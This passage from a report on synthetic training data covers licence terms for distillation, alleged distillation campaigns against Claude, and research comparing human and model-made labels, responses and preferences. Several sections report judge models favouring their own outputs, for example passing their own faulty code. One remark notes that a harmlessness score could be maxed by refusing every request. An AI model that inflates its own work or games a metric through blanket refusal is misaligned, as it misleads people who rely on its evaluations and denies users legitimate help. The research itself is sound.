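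OpenAI does not define "compete" in the agreement. If a hospital has GPT sort patient messages by urgency, then trains a small classifier on those labels for its own use, the first exception covers it. If the hospital sells the classifier to other hospitals, the exception no longer applies, and whether the agreement allows the training depends on whether a message sorter competes with OpenAI, whose models can also sort messages. On a broad reading, almost any language model competes with OpenAI.

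Reward models are another unclear case. A private reward model trained on GPT's judgments arguably only classifies data. But a team that uses it to train a chatbot for sale is indirectly using OpenAI's output to build a competitor.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic give customers ownership of their outputs, but owning a response does not release a customer from the promise not to train a rival model on it.

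A customer who breaks the promise risks losing access. Anthropic normally caps damages at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and OpenAI has a similar cap that does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Either company can also seek an order to stop the conduct. Both send most disputes to private arbitration, so courts have few chances to clarify the terms.

### Why open datasets changed teachers

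These restrictions are especially awkward for a public dataset, whose publisher cannot control what other people train on it. Stanford released Alpaca for academic research only, partly because its responses came from an OpenAI model. Licences for open-weight models remove much of this problem, though they vary:

| Teacher | Licence | Condition on training other models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None, and DeepSeek expressly permits distillation |
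| QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-120B | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Llama 3 | Meta's own | Outputs may improve only Llama models |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own | The name of a distributed student must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 2 | Google's own | A student trained to perform like Gemma carries Google's use restrictions |

The difference between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 licences affects data already in circulation. Xu and colleagues generated the original Magpie sets with Llama 3, so Meta's licence on its face does not allow anyone to train a Qwen or OLMo model on them. If the same data had come from Llama 3.1, the licence would allow this, subject only to the naming rule.

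Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* treat some models distilled from Gemma as derivatives, even if they contain none of its weights, and count offering a derivative through an API as distribution. A company may therefore have to pass Google's restrictions on to its customers even if it never releases its model's weights.

Teams had other reasons besides licensing to switch to open-weight teachers. R1 and QwQ write out their full reasoning, which datasets like OpenThoughts need, while the leading closed services hide or summarise theirs. Published weights also remain available after a company stops offering a model. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody can repeat Alpaca's data generation exactly. The Allen Institute's move to open-weight teachers for Olmo 3 is consistent with all these reasons, as is Ma and colleagues' decision to release data from open-weight teachers under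 permissive licences.

A teacher model with an open licence may itself have been trained on outputs that its developer had no permission to use. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused the developers of several popular open-weight teachers of distilling closed models without permission.

### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it alleged that they had breached its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

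| Developer | Exchanges | Main skills sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against a rubric, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and coordinating tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total, so the total is a poor guide to DeepSeek's case. DeepSeek's share is only about an eighth the size of the final OpenThoughts dataset. That modest number of exchanges could still matter, because DeepSeek allegedly used Claude partly as a reward model, and a few judgements can shape a much larger dataset, as NVIDIA's did.

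Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using account and network records and, in some cases, information from other companies. It published totals and descriptions but not the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution or tell how many of the exchanges ended up in training data. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee the same month. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had yet responded publicly.

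Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), from September, covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a summary in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, more than nine times February's total for all three companies.

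### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a cybersecurity advisory on the large-scale distillation of American models by companies based in China. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

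The agencies also made the stronger claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it. They called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data this way. But showing that distillation is the core would require an estimate of how much it contributed compared with the companies' own research, data and pretraining. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that the published disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

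Some details in the advisory are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose Apache licence permits distillation. These problems do not refute the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had also made, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of a particular model.

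Some Chinese companies and officials have treated distillation as harmful. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reported that ByteDance's founder had barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering legal protection for China's own models and that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance.

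### Ordinary practice, broken promise or security risk

Anthropic and the agencies both call distillation itself legitimate, and Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. Some public arguments do not clearly separate distillation from its misuse. For example, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, defines distillation as a process that uses false accounts, which would exclude Alpaca, OpenThoughts and most other published examples. A law based on this definition could either miss ordinary breaches of contract or cast suspicion on permitted work.

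Fortune (2026) raised the harder question of where standard industry practice begins. Researchers have openly trained on other companies' outputs since at least 2023, so the method is normal. But that does not excuse a customer who agreed not to use it on a competitor's behalf, especially if the customer hid its identity. If Anthropic's account is accurate, breach of contract is the simplest part of its case.

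Anthropic blocks some requests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it argues on security grounds that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep those protections. This is plausible because SFT teaches a student whatever is in the data, and a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to include refusals. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of Zhipu, which Anthropic says distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

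However, a student trained with the teacher company's permission can lack safeguards for the same reason, and a developer can add safeguards to a student trained without permission. The danger comes from releasing a capable model without enough safety work. Unauthorised distillation matters because it lets more developers release capable models sooner, including some developers that the original company would have refused to supply. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, though that does not make the security concern false.

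TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that Garry Tan, who heads the startup accelerator Y Combinator, thinks open developers should be allowed to distil. One argument for allowing it is fairness, since closed developers trained on enormous amounts of text whose authors never agreed to it. Another is competition, because a few companies could otherwise decide who may build on the best models. But a company that cannot restrict distillation has less reason to offer its strongest model to the public, and nobody can recall a dangerous student model once its weights are online. The case for permission is therefore easier to make for ordinary writing or mathematics data than for data that teaches advanced hacking.

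### What the law leaves open

In the United States, copyright probably does little to help model providers stop others from training on their models' outputs. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make a user the author of an AI output, and a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human. An unedited response may therefore have no copyright owner. OpenAI and Anthropic allow for this by assigning their rights in outputs, "if any", to customers.

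This also weakens the licences that people attach to synthetic datasets. A publisher may have no rights to license in the individual responses, although the selection of examples and any human-written instructions can have their own protection. If a response closely reproduces a book or a program, the original author's rights still apply.

Without copyright, a provider depends mainly on its contract, and a contract normally binds only those who accept it. In *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, Hartford argues on this basis that OpenAI's restrictions do not bind people who receive data a customer has shared. OpenAI's wording partly supports him, because responses generated for other users do not count as a customer's own output. His argument is weaker for the customer who publishes the data. Anthropic's terms, for instance, prohibit a customer from supporting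 a third party's attempt to train a competing model, and publishing a dataset could count as such support.

It is also uncertain how far a contract can restrict copying that copyright law allows. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against the data company Bright Data, partly because copyright law overrode them. That case was about scraping public posts, and the ruling may not apply to API customers, who have accepted explicit terms and paid for access.

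Congress had not settled these questions by mid-November 2026, when Hansen was still urging it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A second bill, from October, would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in October that the government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

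The one new related rule concerns hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed licences for advanced chips since 19 November. The rule may make large-scale distillation harder, but it does not change whose outputs anyone may train on.

### Checks before choosing a teacher

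A team should first establish what the student will do and who will use it. If the team plans to sell or publish a general language model, it should use an open-weight teacher whose licence permits this or get written permission from a closed provider. It has a wider choice of teachers if the student is a private classifier.

A team has to check the terms of every model in the pipeline. If it generates all its responses with R1 but uses GPT to write the instructions or choose the better answers, OpenAI's terms also apply. Recording the model, version and provider for each example lets the team remove one source without discarding the whole dataset. The team also has to check which models produced any dataset it borrows, because the dataset's stated licence may not mention those models' terms.

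Providers also change their terms. Anthropic can revise its terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, so the team should save a dated copy when it generates the data. For open-weight models, the team should save the licence that came with the exact version it uses and check whether the company hosting the model adds its own conditions.

Teams with permission to use a closed model should tell the provider before starting a large run. Anthropic looks for high volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow skill, and a legitimate Self-Instruct run could easily look the same. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and Anthropic reported in October that its new defences had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. A customer mistaken for a distiller might receive worse training data without any error message,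 so the team should compare samples from throughout the run with a small set of trusted answers.

Finally, a commercial team should ask who pays if a third party claims the data infringes its copyright. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against many such claims, but only if they followed its terms. R1's MIT licence and QwQ's Apache licence provide no warranty, so a team using either model would normally bear that risk itself.

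## How model-made data compares with human data

A claim that model-made data is as good as human data can mean that its labels are as accurate, that its responses are as well written, or that a student model trained on it performs as well. Data can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model can label tweets more accurately than crowd workers but write Polish emails that read like translations from English, and a student model can learn well from labels that are often wrong. Any comparison also depends on how good the human data is and on who scores the results.

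### ChatGPT's labels against crowd workers' labels

The best-known evidence for model labels comes from political science. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media platforms moderate content. Annotators judged whether each text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, how it framed the issue, and its stance on repealing Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The team gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and Mechanical Turk workers the same written instructions it had given three political science students.

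The researchers defined accuracy as agreement with the students. On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers', and each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label. On the relevance tasks, its accuracy ranged from 83% for tweets by members of Congress to 59% for a sample of tweets from January 2023. Many of the 2023 tweets were about the suspension of particular users, and the prompt had no examples of how to classify them.

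The accuracy figures leave out every text on which two students disagreed, and those were probably the hardest. Because the students' labels were also the standard for accuracy, the study could not have shown that ChatGPT was better than trained annotators. ChatGPT was more consistent, though. Two runs agreed on 91% of labels at the default setting and 97% with less randomness, while two students agreed on 79% and two crowd workers on 56%. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy, and the correlation between them was only 0.36.

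According to the review of earlier work in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), language models match or beat crowd workers on many fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text, but do worse and vary more on subjective ones. Gilardi and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. ChatGPT was less accurate on tasks where the students agreed less, but its lead over the crowd workers tended to be larger on those tasks, so the workers apparently found them even harder.

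### How small label errors change a conclusion

An accuracy figure does not show whether the errors are spread evenly. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether party A or party B talks more about the economy. Each party gave 1,000 speeches, 30% of them about the economy. A model identifies all of these but also wrongly labels 2% of party A's other speeches and 10% of party B's as economic, perhaps because party B uses more business vocabulary. With the model's labels, the shares come out at 31.4% for party A and 37.0% for party B. The labels are 95.8% accurate, yet they produce a statistically significant difference (p is about 0.008) that does not exist. A labeller that got a random 20% of the speeches wrong would be much less accurate, but would put both parties at about 38%.

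*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a general result from Ludwig and colleagues (2025) that if label errors are correlated with other variables in an analysis, its estimates can be wrong even when the average error is small. One possible source of such errors is social-desirability bias, the tendency to give socially acceptable answers. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), this bias in model annotators materially distorted prevalence estimates.

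*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model labels lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and used 13 million labels from 18 models to test 2,361 hypotheses. Conclusions were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and for half with small ones. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and prompts. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one.

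Prompt choices had little effect, accounting for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, and label accuracy accounted for only 8%. Results close to the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05 were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. By trying several models and prompts, a researcher who wanted a false positive could get one for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

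The 31% figure needs careful interpretation because Baumann and colleagues treated the existing human labels as the truth. They also counted a conclusion as wrong if a result crossed the significance threshold, which would sometimes happen with labels from a second team of human coders too. Using a small number of human labels alone also led to errors, with about 20% of conclusions wrong even with 1,000 labels. But human labels alone were much better at preventing false positives. With only 100 of them, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for mixtures of human and model labels without a statistical correction.

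A correction uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the model's error. In the two-party example, a person could label a random 200 of party B's speeches, find that the model overstates the economic share by about 7 points, and subtract that from 37%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that such methods are more efficient if the researcher keeps the model's probability for each label, not just the most likely label. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

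A reward model can average out random mistakes over thousands of preference pairs, but it will learn a mistake that the labeller makes consistently. Annotation accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether labels are safe to train on, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

### How good the responses are

People often like a model's writing at least as much as a person's. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate responses from four models of that year alongside human-written texts, including professional news summaries and how-to guides. The human texts averaged 3.62 out of 5, and the models' averages ranged from 3.49 to 3.79.

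Preference is a poor test of correctness. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

Outside English, a response can be correct and still sound foreign. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data for PLLuM, a family of language models funded by the Polish government. The paper gives the example of an email in the style of GPT-4 that asks a professor for an appointment. The email does what the request requires, but it opens with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which is not idiomatic in Polish. Polish emails also follow different punctuation rules. After a greeting that ends in a comma, the next line should begin with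 a lower-case letter, and no comma should follow the closing phrase before the signature.

Early PLLuM models switched between Polish and English conventions. Fewer than 100 well-written example emails by humans were enough to fix this. Some English habits returned during preference training, even though people had labelled the pairs, because many of the responses they preferred came from models trained mainly on English. Annotators can only choose among the responses they are given, so their labels do not remove a fault that all the candidates share.

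The PLLuM observations come from one project, not a controlled comparison of human and model-made data. About 49% of the training examples came from people, 44% came from existing annotated datasets that the team converted automatically, and only 7% were synthetic. The teacher models the team used are also old now. A current one may well write better Polish, but a fluent speaker should check a sample of its responses before a team relies on it.

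### Training on AI feedback and human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) is the most direct comparison of human and model preference labels. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used for InstructGPT. RLAIF replaces the human preference labels with labels from a language model.

The team used three collections of response pairs that people had already labelled, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For RLAIF, it had PaLM 2 Large, then one of Google's strongest models, label the pairs again. The model explained its reasoning before choosing, and the team averaged its verdicts over both orders of the responses. The label was a probability, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. The team then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels,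 and used each to train a copy of the same small PaLM 2 model. People judged the results:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to SFT only | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to SFT only | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. For harmless conversation, people rated 88% of responses harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after SFT alone. AI feedback has a clear advantage here, but a harmless response is not necessarily useful, and a model could score 100% by refusing every request.

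The gains did not depend on a much stronger labeller. With a labeller the same size as the student, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. Adding AI feedback to human feedback did no better than human feedback alone, although the researchers thought other ways of combining them might work.

This is strong evidence that model labels can replace most human preference labels for everyday tasks, particularly because people did the final scoring. But the model labels were not independent of human ones, because the team chose the prompt for each task by testing which wording agreed best with a few thousand human labels. The tasks were also easy for an ordinary reader to judge, so it remains an open question how far the results extend to law or medicine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, accepts that AI feedback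 can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue, but cautions that it inherits many of the same problems.

### LIMA's thousand examples

The best-known argument for human-written SFT data comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained LLaMA 65B on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from popular posts on Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an older research collection. For comparison, they trained the same base model on Alpaca's 52,000 model-made examples.

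Crowd workers compared responses to 300 test instructions and generally preferred LIMA's to Alpaca's. They rated LIMA's responses as equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, the model that had written Alpaca's data, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues concluded, much like the Berkeley researchers who studied imitation, that SFT mainly teaches a model which style and format to use.

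LIMA does not show that human responses are generally better than a model's, because its data was also more carefully curated than Alpaca's. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated answers, removed any that were too short or too long, and gave the responses a uniform tone. Nobody had selected Alpaca's responses in this way. They also trained LLaMA 7B on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers with these filters and, separately, on 2,000 without them. People had written both sets, but the model trained on the filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point scale.

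The test instructions may also have favoured LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300, and they acknowledge that the test writers were in contact with those writing training examples. LIMA is still good evidence that a small, carefully chosen dataset can beat a large careless one, but its finding about quantity has not held for reasoning data such as OpenThoughts, where larger datasets helped.

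### Replacing the last of the human examples

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones while keeping the total number fixed. They studied two kinds of task based on an evidence text. In fact verification, the student model decides whether the text supports a claim, and in question answering, it answers a question about the text. Their eight datasets included material ranging from scientific papers to news and fairy tales. GPT-3.5 generated the synthetic examples by using each text and a few human examples to write new claims with labels or new questions with answers.

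On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with model-written ones made the student only slightly worse, but replacing the last 10% lowered its performance much more. With 5,000 training examples, a student did reliably better if 125 of them were human than if none were. The pattern also appeared in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, and when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the data.

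To find out how much synthetic data would have the same effect as a few human examples, Ashok and May fitted a curve to the scores of students trained only on synthetic data:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

Here $y$ is the student's score and $x$ is the number of synthetic examples. On this curve, every doubling of the synthetic data adds the same number of points. Suppose each doubling adds one point and a student has 2,000 synthetic examples. If adding 200 human examples raises the score by three points, getting the same gain from synthetic data would take three doublings, or 14,000 more examples.

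Estimates of how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones varied widely. The estimate was about 17,000 on WANLI, a dataset of paired sentences. The average was about 282,000 on the fairy tales, while the median was only 237 on FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. The largest figures come from extending the curve far beyond the data, so they mean little more than that extra synthetic examples had almost stopped helping.

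Human examples may help because they teach the conventions of a particular test, whose questions were also written by people. GPT-3.5's questions and answers were longer than people's, and its examples copied more wording from the evidence. A few human examples could correct these differences without teaching the student model anything more about the task. Ashok and May tested student models on fact-verification datasets the models had not been trained on, and those trained on more synthetic data still scored lower. That makes the explanation less likely, though human-made datasets may share some conventions.

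On most of the fact-verification datasets, the synthetic examples contained fewer duplicates than the human ones, so they were not simply repetitive. The experiments used narrow tasks with short answers, so the 125-example figure may not apply to a general assistant. Collecting a few hundred human examples of the intended task still makes sense, especially because a team needs some for testing anyway.

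For Polish, human examples did not make up for a base model's limited knowledge of Poland. Pęzik and colleagues tested their models on 600 questions about Polish language and culture. Llama-3.1-70B scored 38.67 after training on the Polish instruction data, while Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 47.83. When the team first continued pretraining the model on about 150 billion tokens of Polish text, it scored 65.17 after training on the same instruction data.

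### How reliable the human annotators are

Human annotators disagree too often for their labels to be a perfect standard. Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers, the researchers and GPT-4 compare the same 50 pairs of responses, and counted half a point when only one of two annotators called a tie. Crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time, researchers agreed with each other 78% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 78% to 79% of the time. On a task like this, it would be suspicious if a model judge agreed with people 95% of the time.

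Hosking and colleagues found a more serious problem, which is that people tend to believe confident writing. They told models to respond cautiously, normally or assertively, and asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The researchers then checked 300 of the responses themselves as a more careful standard. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of responses:

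| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the responses became more assertive, crowd workers marked fewer errors while the researchers found more. The cautious responses were also shorter, which left less room for errors. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to a few responses. The gap between the researchers and the crowd workers is much too large for the small sample to explain. The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many presumably did not.

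Overall ratings have a similar weakness. When a separate group of workers scored the responses from 1 to 5, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors had much less effect. Assertiveness correlated with the quality score at 0.68. Good responses may simply sound more confident, but a reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward confidence itself. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

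A model would not necessarily be a better labeller, since some LLM judges also overrate authoritative writing. For factual questions, a few careful experts are a better standard than a crowd or a model without reference material.

### Crowd workers who use language models

Some data collected from people is written by models, because the people paid to write it use chatbots. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from older human ones and recorded the workers' keystrokes, including copying and pasting. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

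The sample was only 46 summaries, and allowing for sampling error widens the range to 20–61%. The task was also tedious for a person and easy for ChatGPT. However, the keystroke data support the estimate. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Most of the summaries it labelled as synthetic shared little text with the abstract, so the workers had not just pasted parts of the original.

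In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They estimated, mainly from pasting and other browser activity, that fewer than 10% of participants on the crowdsourcing site Prolific used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no use. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the quality of the data fell.

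These figures include people who only used a chatbot to polish their own answer, and the researchers could not confirm any individual case. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing model-written responses. Most of them relied on signs such as an AI-like writing style, so they probably missed some cases and wrongly suspected some people.

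When workers secretly use chatbots, human and model-made data look more alike than they are. This is unlikely to explain the crowd workers' poor results in Gilardi and colleagues' study, because workers who had all used ChatGPT would probably have agreed on more than 56% of labels. Secret chatbot use matters more for written responses. A team that pays for human writing should record keystrokes with the writers' consent and check who did the work, because otherwise it may be buying an unknown model's output.

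### Judges that favour their own responses

Using an LLM judge to compare human and model-made data also risks self-preference bias, the judge's tendency to favour its own responses, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model may write better responses and deserve its high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own responses with trusted "gold" judgements. If a judge gives its own response 8 and a rival's 6, and the gold scores are also 8 and 6, there is no bias.

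Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or passing a unit test. They measured how often a judge model passed a response that had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

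On simple formatting requirements, most of the 12 judges had ratios between 1.0 and 1.5, though the bias was statistically clear for only two. On programming problems, GPT-5 was far more likely to pass faulty code if it had written the code itself, with a ratio of about 20. It was still the most accurate judge of code, at 97%.

Part of such a ratio may come from the difficulty of the problems rather than favouritism, since a model that gets a problem wrong will often miss the same mistake when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a fair test must compare how the judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats a wrong answer from an equally capable model. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained after they controlled for difficulty. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), however, ten judges showed no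 significant self-preference on average after controlling for quality, although individual judges varied a lot.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored against detailed criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points too high when measured against a panel of judges, while some other models scored themselves more strictly than they scored unrelated models. The panel is an imperfect standard because its judges were also language models. In the tests with objective requirements, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias was also considerably worse when judges compared two responses directly, which is how teams usually make preference pairs and calculate win rates.

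### Preference leakage

A judge model can also give inflated scores to a student model because the student's training data was written by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this "preference leakage" in their paper of that name. The data writer and the judge may be the same model or belong to the same family, or one may have learned from the other. This is a particular risk when evaluating model-made data, because teams often use the best available model both to write the data and to judge the result.

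Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 instructions, and trained a separate student on each set of responses. They then compared two students at a time, with both of their teachers acting as judges. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, their preference leakage score simplifies to:

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-W_{ij}}{W_{ii}+W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-W_{ji}}{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}\right)$$

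Suppose each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%. Both fractions are then 20/100, so the score is 20%. The average scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
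| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with high scores included Gemini, so some of the effect may come from Gemini's preferences differing from those of the other two. A score near zero doesn't prove that both judges are fair, since they could share a bias.

The effect weakened as the judges became less closely related to the teachers. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers, replacing the judges with other models from the same generation of each family lowered the score from 23.6% to 8.9%, and using older generations lowered it to 2.8%. The score was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the teachers labelled preference pairs for DPO instead of writing the responses.

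The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small classifier identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time, so students evidently pick up recognisable habits of style and format. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The leakage score involves no human judgement, so it cannot show which judge is right. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The rate at which GPT-4 chose that response when people preferred the other was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate of the opposite mistake. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but telling GPT-4 about the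 problem in the prompt did not help.

The main comparisons of human and model-made data depend less on such judges than one might expect:

| Comparison | Who or what scored it |
|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues, labels | trained annotators |
| Baumann and colleagues, conclusions | existing human labels |
| Lee and colleagues, AI and human feedback | people |
| Zhou and colleagues, LIMA and Alpaca | crowd workers, then GPT-4 |
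| Zhou and colleagues, filtered and unfiltered answers | ChatGPT |
| Ashok and May, replacing human examples | accuracy and word overlap on human-written tests |
| Pęzik and colleagues, Polish knowledge | automatic checks of the answers |

ChatGPT's scores for the filtered and unfiltered answers carry little risk of preference leakage, because both training sets came from Stack Exchange. Of the experiments described earlier, Peng and colleagues' 2023 study has a much greater risk than Ma and colleagues' comparison with Magpie, because GPT-4 was both teacher and judge in the former but only the judge in the latter.

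## What each kind of data costs, and what a fixed budget buys

Most comparisons of human and model-made data use the same number of examples of each. But a team with a fixed budget can buy about a hundred model-made examples for the price of one human preference judgement. Even if each human example is better, training on the larger model-made dataset may produce a better model.

### Pricing a model-made dataset

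Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The price of a dataset is roughly:

$$\text{cost} = N \times \frac{t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}} + J}{k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples the team wants to keep. For each attempt, the teacher reads $t_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $t_{\text{out}}$, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token. Judging the result costs $J$. The filters keep a share $k$ of the attempts. Dividing by $k$ accounts for the rejected examples, which cost as much to make as the ones kept.

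Suppose a team wants 50,000 examples and its filters keep 80% of attempts, so it pays for 62,500 attempts. Each attempt uses 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens from the teacher. The same model then judges the attempt, using 1,200 input tokens (the instruction, the response and a scoring guide) and 200 output tokens.

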